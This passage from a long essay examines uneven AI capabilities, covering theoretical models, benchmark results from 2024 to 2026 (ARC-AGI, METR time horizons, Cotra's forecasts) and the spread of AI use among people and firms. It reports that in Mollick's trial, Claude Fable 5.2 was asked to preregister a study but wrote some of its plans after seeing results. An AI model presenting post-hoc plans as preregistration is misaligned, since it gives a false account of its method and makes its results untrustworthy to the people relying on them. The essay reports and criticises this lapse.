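Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, and a user considers it safe if the spans are shorter than 6 metres. The average span is 5 metres, so the bridge seems safe. But someone walking across spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones. Weighted by distance, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, which is too long. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are placed at random, the average gap around a randomly chosen task is exactly twice the average gap between points, and the expected error is twice what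 the average gap would suggest.

An average score can therefore mislead a user even if it is accurate. How badly it misleads depends on how the benchmark's designers choose their questions. If they drew them from the same distribution as the user's own work, the average would be right for that user, although it still wouldn't show which tasks the AI will fail. A user who can't tell which tasks the AI does well has to use it for all of them or none, and may sensibly reject an AI that would have been excellent for a fifth of their work. If they could tell, they could use the AI for those tasks and do the rest themselves. Gans also shows that users can be slow to learn from experience where the AI is reliable, which would lengthen the deployment lag.

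In this model, adding knowledge makes AI more reliable but no less uneven. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80 percent of the distance the user covers. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

The weak areas need not stay below human level. If AI matches people wherever the span is 1 metre or less, it reaches human level on the 2-metre spans after one doubling and on the 8-metre spans after three, so the two dates are always two doublings apart. Faster progress brings the dates closer together without making the profile any smoother, as in the earlier example of a rising general index.

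The constant unevenness follows from the assumption that new knowledge arrives in the same random pattern as the old. Gans treats more even coverage as a separate kind of improvement. If developers spaced the same number of known points evenly instead of randomly, the average error that users experience would fall by half. Developers who find and fill the longest gaps would be doing roughly this.

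### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look for the cause in the training process itself. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces its error on the training objective. Shu and Wei treat the total size of these steps as a budget, *B*, and divide it among the model's capabilities. Capability *i* receives a weight *Wᵢ*, and the weights add up to *B*. Apart from small errors, their trade-off theorem states that

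gain in capability *i* ≥ *α* × *Wᵢ*

sum of all gains ≤ *β* × *B*

where *α* and *β* are the least and the most improvement that one unit of the budget can buy. If one capability gets a larger weight and the budget stays the same, the guaranteed gains of the others must fall.

Suppose the budget is 100 units, *α* is 0.5, and ten capabilities get 10 units each. Each capability then gains at least 5 points. If the developers raise programming to 55 units, the other nine get 5 units each, and their guaranteed gain falls to 2.5 points each.

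The theorem assumes that each capability changes smoothly as the parameters change, that training makes none of the capabilities worse, and that *α* and *β* are the same for all of them. It also assumes no synergy, meaning that practice at one capability doesn't improve another. Shu and Wei expect synergy to be common, because capabilities can share parts of the network, and where it is strong the trade-off may disappear.

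Even when its conditions hold, the theorem limits only the guaranteed gains, so actual gains could stay the same or rise. The link between budget and gain is also nearly circular, because Shu and Wei measure a capability's share of each step by how much that step changes the capability. Real budgets also grow from one model to the next, so a neglected capability can receive a smaller share and still improve faster than before. The general factor in benchmark scores suggests a good deal of synergy, though bigger budgets would produce some of the same correlation.

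Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they make testable predictions. They expect unevenness early in training to predict unevenness at the end better than model size does. They also expect a neglected capability to revive if developers add a training objective aimed at it. If they are right about the second, many lasting gaps reflect developers' priorities more than the limits of the technology.

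### A network that learned part of what it needed

Researchers rarely know what intermediate steps a large language model needs for a task, so they can't easily tell which step it is missing. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) used very small networks and a game in which he knew every step. In each round, the network sees four weights, each in one of five slots. The lower layer of the game is the total weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot's total. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a total in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds that this total will be low, medium or high in the next round.

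Tsiokos trained the networks only to predict these probabilities and never gave them the totals. To find out what they had learned, he used a probe, a simple program that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. Before training, the probe could read the first slot's total on 26 to 37 percent of boards, and afterwards on 97 to 98 percent. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, its success rate fell from 24–37 percent to 5–10 percent. When Tsiokos changed the game so that all five slots mattered, the probe could read all five totals well.

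On average, the networks' predictions were almost perfect, but on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test them, the predicted probabilities were as wrong as if the switch had been in the opposite position. In a later round of the study, three networks were each tested on 24,435 boards. Together they misjudged whether the first total was low, medium or high 473 times, and in 433 of those cases the total was close to one of the two cutoffs. The networks had learned the lower layer well enough for typical boards, but not for boards where a small difference in weight changes the answer.

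This explains fewer than half of the failures he examined. The networks failed on 42 of 162 selected sequences. In 20 of these failures the network had also misjudged the current board, in 3 it had lost track of earlier rounds, and Tsiokos could not explain the remaining 19. When he supplied the exact totals as an extra input, misjudged boards almost disappeared, but one network in three still failed his overall test.

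Further training could also destroy an ability a network already had. Tsiokos took networks that computed the totals correctly on all 1,555 test cases and trained them on the prediction task. After one training step with the usual method, the three networks were right on only 393, 5 and 518 cases. When he blocked the influence of the prediction task, they still got all 1,555 right. This looks like the competition between capabilities that Shu and Wei describe, although Tsiokos did not establish the mechanism. He trained only three networks for each condition. Each had about 40,000 parameters, so large models may behave differently.

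### What the experts named as missing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked experts what stands between current AI and systems that could automate most cognitive work. The blog post that summarises its report, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six limitations:

| Limitation | Why it matters | Possible sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | The results of strategic decisions take a long time to appear | AI wins an essay prize with human judges |
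| Tasks that take people a long time | Many jobs require staying on track for days or weeks | Longer tasks completed, in software and beyond it |
| Complex environments | A Claude model put in charge of a vending machine made no profit | Better results in field tests like this one |
| Reliability | Small errors add up, often without any sign of doubt | Fewer invented facts, and success at long chains of reasoning |
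| Adaptability | Workers learn on the job | Models that update themselves in real use |
| Original insight | AI-written research papers mostly recycled existing ideas | AI-written papers accepted by leading journals |

Several of these overlap with Toner's causes, but the list puts more emphasis on reliability. Even a small error rate compounds over a long task, so an AI that gets 99 percent of steps right will complete a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

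AISI mostly interviewed experts who think larger language models will be enough to reach this level, so its list gives little weight to objections as fundamental as Mitchell's. But these experts have no obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps. The list is already becoming outdated. AISI says the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, while METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

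### Will the gaps close?

Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she expects the period before then to be long and uneven enough to matter, because a computer still can't grade a business strategy and a model still can't visit a laboratory. The best evidence for this is that failures recur. Models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" until developers fixed the problem. By April 2026 Karpathy's example was the car wash riddle, which leading models could still get wrong even though they could restructure large code bases. Each fix seems to remove one weakness but not the tendency to have them, as Mitchell's account would predict.

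Those who expect the gaps to fade can point to the general factor, since a model that improves at one thing usually improves at others. They can also argue that weaknesses shrink when developers target them. Models got better at chess, probably through more data, and the best system in the Cambridge profiles led the others mainly in capabilities where AI had been weak. Both examples fit Shu and Wei's prediction that neglected capabilities recover once developers attend to them. Finally, once AI can do AI research, it could work on whatever weaknesses remain. Toner describes a related hope for "drop-in remote workers", systems that could take over any job done at a computer without the employer reorganising anything.

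The argument from automated research is the most powerful of these if it works, but verification limits it too. To improve a model's business strategy, an automated researcher would still need to find out which strategies are good, and that can take years however fast it thinks. It could avoid this only by finding a learning method that generalises much better from existing feedback, which would remove a cause of unevenness rather than just one more of its effects.

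A test could distinguish between the two forecasts if it included domains that developers had not trained for. An independent group could write new tasks in, say, twenty domains and give them to human experts and to each new generation of models. About half the domains would be ones developers already work on, such as programming, and the rest would be valuable jobs with no automatic score, such as Toner's grant administration. If AI catches up with people about as fast in the second group as in the first, general ability is closing the gaps and unevenness should fade. If it catches up only where developers have aimed their training, the gaps will last until developers find and fill them one at a time. The tasks would have to stay secret, because developers can train models on a published test that is marked automatically.

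On present evidence the second result seems more likely, at least for work that depends on unwritten context or physical experience. But for partly capable AI to be in wide use first, the gaps only have to last longer than the deployment lag. AISI already described AI as performing at expert level in some areas of mathematics and coding. If the gaps are filled one at a time, those systems would probably have years to spread. A rapid rise in general ability, most plausibly through automated research, could shorten that time.

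## 2024 to 2026: which gaps closed and which remain

Several of AI's best-known weaknesses almost disappeared between 2024 and late 2026, at least on the tests researchers built to expose them. On other tests, AI still did much worse than people. How fast these gaps close affects the order of arrival, because AI can't surpass humans in every domain until the last gap has closed.

| Weakness and test | Human reference | Earlier result | Latest result | Conditions |
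|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a visual rule (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2%, average of ordinary adults | 41%, 2025 | 97.5%, July 2026 | Models from different developers |
| Learning an unfamiliar game (ARC-AGI-3) | 100%, second-best of ten first-time players | 0.37%, March 2026 (0.50% after rescoring) | 62.7%, September 2026 | 99.9% with settings that suit the model |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 42 points for a perfect paper | 35 points, 2025 | 42 points, July 2026 | New problems every year |
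| Research tasks at OpenAI that take a person 2–4 hours | Length estimated from human work | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | Real work, so the tasks vary |
| Reading analogue clocks (ClockBench) | 90.1% | single result | 50.1%, 2026 AI Index | Best model |
| Working with scientific papers (PaperArena) | 83.5%, PhD experts | single result | 38.8%, 2026 AI Index | Several agents working together |
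| Replicating astrophysics papers (ReplicationBench) | The published results | single result | Below 20%, 2026 AI Index | Best systems |

The results for clocks, scientific papers and replication come from the 2026 AI Index, a yearly review from Stanford University that R&D World summarises. The Index also reports that the best models answered 93 percent of graduate-level science questions correctly in 2025, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. They beat the average human chemist on a chemistry test but scored only 33 percent on questions about Earth observation. Of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5 percent used real clinical data, so high scores in medicine are weak evidence of how well AI would treat patients.

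Much stronger models have come out since the Index's tests, so these gaps have probably narrowed. It is hard to guess by how much, because models were already excellent at mathematics when the best of them still misread half the clocks.

Some gaps exist because a product lacks a tool, which is a much shallower problem than poor reasoning but can still make the product useless for a task. A TikTok creator asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds, and the app confidently reported a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and guessed that a fix might take another year.

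### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Alberto recalls in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that early in 2025 the foundation's second test, ARC-AGI-2, looked far harder for AI than the first. By July 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the older test and 90.4 percent on the newer one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

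The third test, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no prior knowledge solved all the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring compares AI with a human player on each level:

level score = (human player's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

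The AI is compared with the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 percent. An AI that completed every level but took twice as many actions as that person would score 25 percent. A score of 62.7 percent could therefore mean that an AI completed everything with about 26 percent more actions than this fairly good player, or that it played very efficiently but failed more than a third of the test. Many ordinary people would also score well below 100 percent.

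At the launch, the best model scored 0.37 percent. ARC Prize later revised its results, raising the best March score to 0.50 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. Alberto noted at that point that if the trend continued, AI would reach the top of the test by the end of the year. Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at the start of September.

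These scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and records what has happened. ARC Prize's official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran Sol with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and reported 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official score, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes only a tripling to the settings, so something else may explain the rest of the difference.

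Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and the test cost $19,000 to run instead of $26,000. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

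The lower figure is better for comparing developers, because the standard harness is the same for every model, while the higher figure is closer to what a customer could get. The gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining weakness was in keeping track of its own earlier work, and that suitable software could make up for this within a game. A job lasting days or weeks would need much more help of this kind.

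### How long a task AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR first recorded how long a set of tasks took skilled people who knew the field but not the particular project. It then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. The paper covers 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

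A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do any task of up to two hours, since it fails half the tasks of that length. METR's original figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and only 25 minutes at 80 percent. The fitted curve has roughly this form:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls. The two figures for GPT-5 imply a *b* of about 0.8. The same curve then gives a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, a 90 percent horizon of about nine minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. The last of these is an extrapolation from the curve and could be well off, but it illustrates why an employer who needs near-perfect work may see little use in a model with a horizon of hours.

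Measured progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. A later correction lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth. METR (2026) also reports that the revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was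 3.5 minutes, so METR's chart overstates how much AI improved in the first part of its rise after 2023 and understates how much it improved later.

By early 2026 the strongest models could do nearly every task in METR's suite. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model completes almost all the tasks, few failures are left to show where its success rate falls to 50 percent, and one more success or failure on a long task could move the estimate by hours. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one for comparison.

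*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, which few earlier tests had measured.

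### Computer screens and roads

METR's main task suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which favour AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) also estimated horizons for other kinds of work. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

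A factor of 40 is about 5.3 doublings, and a factor of 100 is about 6.6. With a doubling time of four months, computer use would stay roughly two years behind software. Although the gap in ability is large, this delay is only half the four-year deployment lag I used earlier.

Driving improved more slowly. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate, a sixteenfold improvement takes six years and eight months, compared with 16 months in a domain that doubles every four months. If both domains need a sixteenfold improvement to match humans, at those rates they will get there more than five years apart.

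Tesla's system is a single product, and driving is a small part of physical work, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to nursing or plumbing. The estimate also predates the models of 2026. But it supports the expectation that physical skills will come late. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, so the evidence from driving suggests a long delay rather than a permanent limit.

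### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions about tasks AI might do by the end of the year. In each of five fields she chose an easier task, which she gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing, and a harder one, which she gave about a 20 percent chance. She scored the predictions as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a good deal of help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

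| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
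| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. By mid-August it had clearly managed two of the easier ones, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Her forecast for METR's 50 percent horizon already looked too cautious by early March.

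AI was furthest ahead in mathematics. The AI systems that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad all failed the hardest problem, but several systems got perfect scores in 2026. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that software could check. Cotra still hesitated over the prediction about a paper, because several people told her the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write one. AI may therefore have met the harder requirement, mathematical ability, before it could write well enough for a paper.

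How AI compares with a child at Pokémon depends on what one measures. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Fable finished a later version in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. She suggests comparing computation instead. Her very rough figures are 10¹⁵ operations a second for a child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. On those figures, a child uses about as much computation in 50 hours as the model does in processing 450 million tokens. The comparison leaves out the model's training and everything the child learned before playing.

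Planning a wedding requires far less intellect than solving an open problem in mathematics, but it involves many small, connected tasks, such as finding a venue, negotiating with caterers, and keeping track of guests and seating. AI can do most of these separately, but doing one very well doesn't make up for a mistake in another, such as forgetting to confirm the caterer. Cotra expected poor reliability and judgement to cause trouble in a project of that size. She also pointed out that people would pay for such a service, so if AI could already do it, someone would probably have noticed.

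### A trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and one of the researchers on the consulting experiment with GPT-4, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he asked whether it was AGI, which he defined there as an AI that can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people in person, and most complete jobs. He concluded that Fable almost met it and called the model "Jagged AGI".

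He had used the same term in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. At that time he meant models that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that users often needed expertise to know where they worked. By November 2026 he thought the unevenness had become harder to describe because it no longer consisted mainly of simple errors or invented facts.

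Fable turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console on the first try. There were no public instructions, so it read the code of the two programs that controlled the keyboard and wrote six games. Mollick also asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year while taking 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about public works before they went out to tender. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his business students, but he stopped before the launch, so the trial didn't test whether Fable could run the company.

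For another test, Fable built a website based on a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the content, but the first version was tedious, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems that did not account for what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but it found none of them on its own.

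The academic paper had similar faults. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found data and wrote the analysis. It estimated that registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17 percent when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the research design was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publishing the methods before seeing the results. Fable instead kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

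The paper's length and poor editing are only irritating, but the failure to preregister makes its results less trustworthy. Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and estimated that people would have needed months to do the work. No human had fully checked the results, and doing so would take up some of the time saved.

This is one user's account, with no control group or fixed scoring, and Mollick sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had shown poor taste or the instructions were poor. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes a similar weakness in a rival model. He writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it had been negative. In *AI #196* he calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, which fits Cotra's doubts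 about mathematical papers.

### Do tests close faster than abilities?

The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores could mean that gaps in AI capabilities close within months once developers work on them, or that developers learn to pass a test faster than their models acquire the ability it is meant to measure. Results on a similar test that developers haven't seen would help distinguish these explanations.

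A private set of interactive puzzles called Witness provides such a test. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though they can't show what data Anthropic used. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so such training was possible.

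The results in mathematics are harder to explain in this way. A model can't be trained on the answer to a question that no one has answered, so AI must have acquired an ability that extends beyond its tests. But software can check a formal proof, which gives developers as much automatic feedback as they want. Mathematics therefore shows that gaps can close quickly where software can check the work, but it is much weaker evidence about weddings or editing.

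Cotra noted the same bias in her own forecasts. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Any benchmark with a clear score has this problem to some extent, so average progress on benchmarks probably overstates average progress on the tasks people do at work.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing test results with data on how AI performs inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of four hours. For newer models, Naam extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a rise of about five points has accompanied each doubling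 of METR's 80 percent horizon. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

Part of this difference comes from the people used for comparison. METR's testers are unfamiliar with the project, and an expert who knows it, such as a company's own researcher, could be up to ten times faster, finishing a tester's five-hour task in half an hour. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which may well reflect the messiness of real work.

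Naam also argues that real performance is improving much more slowly than forecasters expected, but the evidence on this is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. In March the agents had completed only 23 percent of tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim concerns the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, which he says grew slowly from June to October. Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks that they still often fail, without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

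An agent that completes a four-hour task one time in three can still save a researcher time if checking the result takes a few minutes, but it would be a liability if no one checked. Success rates also vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

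Tasks done by Epoch AI's own staff are a more direct test of whether high scores carry over to real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on such tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small employer's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they are all cognitive work, so a lack of physical skill can't explain the result.

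On this evidence, gaps close within months when developers can score the task automatically and choose to work on it. The skill carries over to similar tasks, but less than the scores suggest. Judgement, self-checking and dependability have also improved. Otherwise, Mollick could not have got a promising research paper from an hour's work. But these abilities remain well behind the ones that tests measure best.

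How quickly gaps close after they are discovered also affects the order of arrival. ARC Prize previewed an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, and Astra nearly completed the full test, with suitable settings, in September 2026. That is little more than a year, far less than a four-year deployment lag. If the remaining gaps closed as quickly and at the same time, the systems of late 2026 would have little time to spread before broadly superhuman AI arrived, and any partly capable AI in wide use would mostly be older. METR's test-design task and Epoch's employee standard would give better warning of this than another set of puzzles, because an AI can pass them only by producing work that its colleagues would use.

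## 2022 to 2026: how far partly capable AI has spread

By the end of 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week. But only about a fifth of US firms used AI, and the world economy was growing more slowly than it had before the pandemic. Partly capable AI has reached individuals much faster than organisations, and its effect on economic output is still hard to detect.

### More than a billion people a week

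OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced a million users five days later. The company's later figures, which come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, count people who use ChatGPT at least once a week:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
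| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The last figure is about one person in seven worldwide. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT approached a billion users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after complaints about GPT-5 and stronger competition slowed its growth in autumn 2025. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, a billion people a month use Google's Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion a month for its assistant in 2025. The three totals can't simply be added together, because many people use more than one assistant and a monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one.

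A weekly user may have asked only one question that week. Payment is a somewhat better sign of usefulness, and over 100 million people, about one user in twelve, pay for ChatGPT. Still, if wide use means that a great many people use partly capable AI, it happened within two or three years of ChatGPT's release. It helped that people already had browsers and phones and could give instructions in ordinary language.

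### A fifth of American firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Until autumn 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function. The figures up to November 2025 come from EIG, a US policy research group, and the latest come from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

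| Date | Question | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |

Most of the jump between the two halves of this series, a rise of nearly three quarters in two months, must come from the new wording, since a firm that used AI only for advertisements or bookkeeping could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Adoption more than doubled in under two years on the old question and rose by about 2.5 percentage points in six months on the new one. At that pace, half of US firms would use AI in 2032. This straight-line forecast is crude, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster.

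Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to be using it within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The next winter, firms were slightly too optimistic. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, their plans implied that 22 percent would use AI within six months, but the actual share in May was a little lower.

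The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because large firms adopt it more often. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of all firms used it, but weighting each firm by its number of workers raises that figure to 32 percent. Adoption also varies by industry. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers. Most firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, and their staff use it mainly for writing and editing.

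Large companies have gone further. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. That is far above the Census figure, but most American firms have only a few employees. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue.

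The survey also covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves. Among the billion-dollar organisations, 40 percent were scaling agents beyond pilot projects, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Agents had spread furthest in software engineering at technology companies, where 31 percent of respondents reported scaling them. Across all industries, no more than 12 percent reported scaling them in any one business function. This fits the earlier expectation that AI would spread first in software.

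Only 37 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey attributed any of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Some may be overestimating their gains, or the time they save may not lead to extra sales or lower costs. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers if the whole industry uses AI to cut costs, so real benefits may not show up in profits. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it no obvious reason to understate the effect on profits.

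### Ordinary economic growth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Growth averaged 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). These rates are far below the roughly 19 percent a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. If the IMF is right about 2026 and 2027, output will have grown by about 10 percent over the three years from 2025 through 2027, and it would have to grow by 81 percent in 2028 to double within four years.

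War in the Middle East has slowed growth, which would have been slower still without AI. The IMF mainly credits investment in AI infrastructure. Building data centres and making chips raises output whether or not anyone later finds a good use for them. This investment therefore shows that investors expect a lot from AI, not that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

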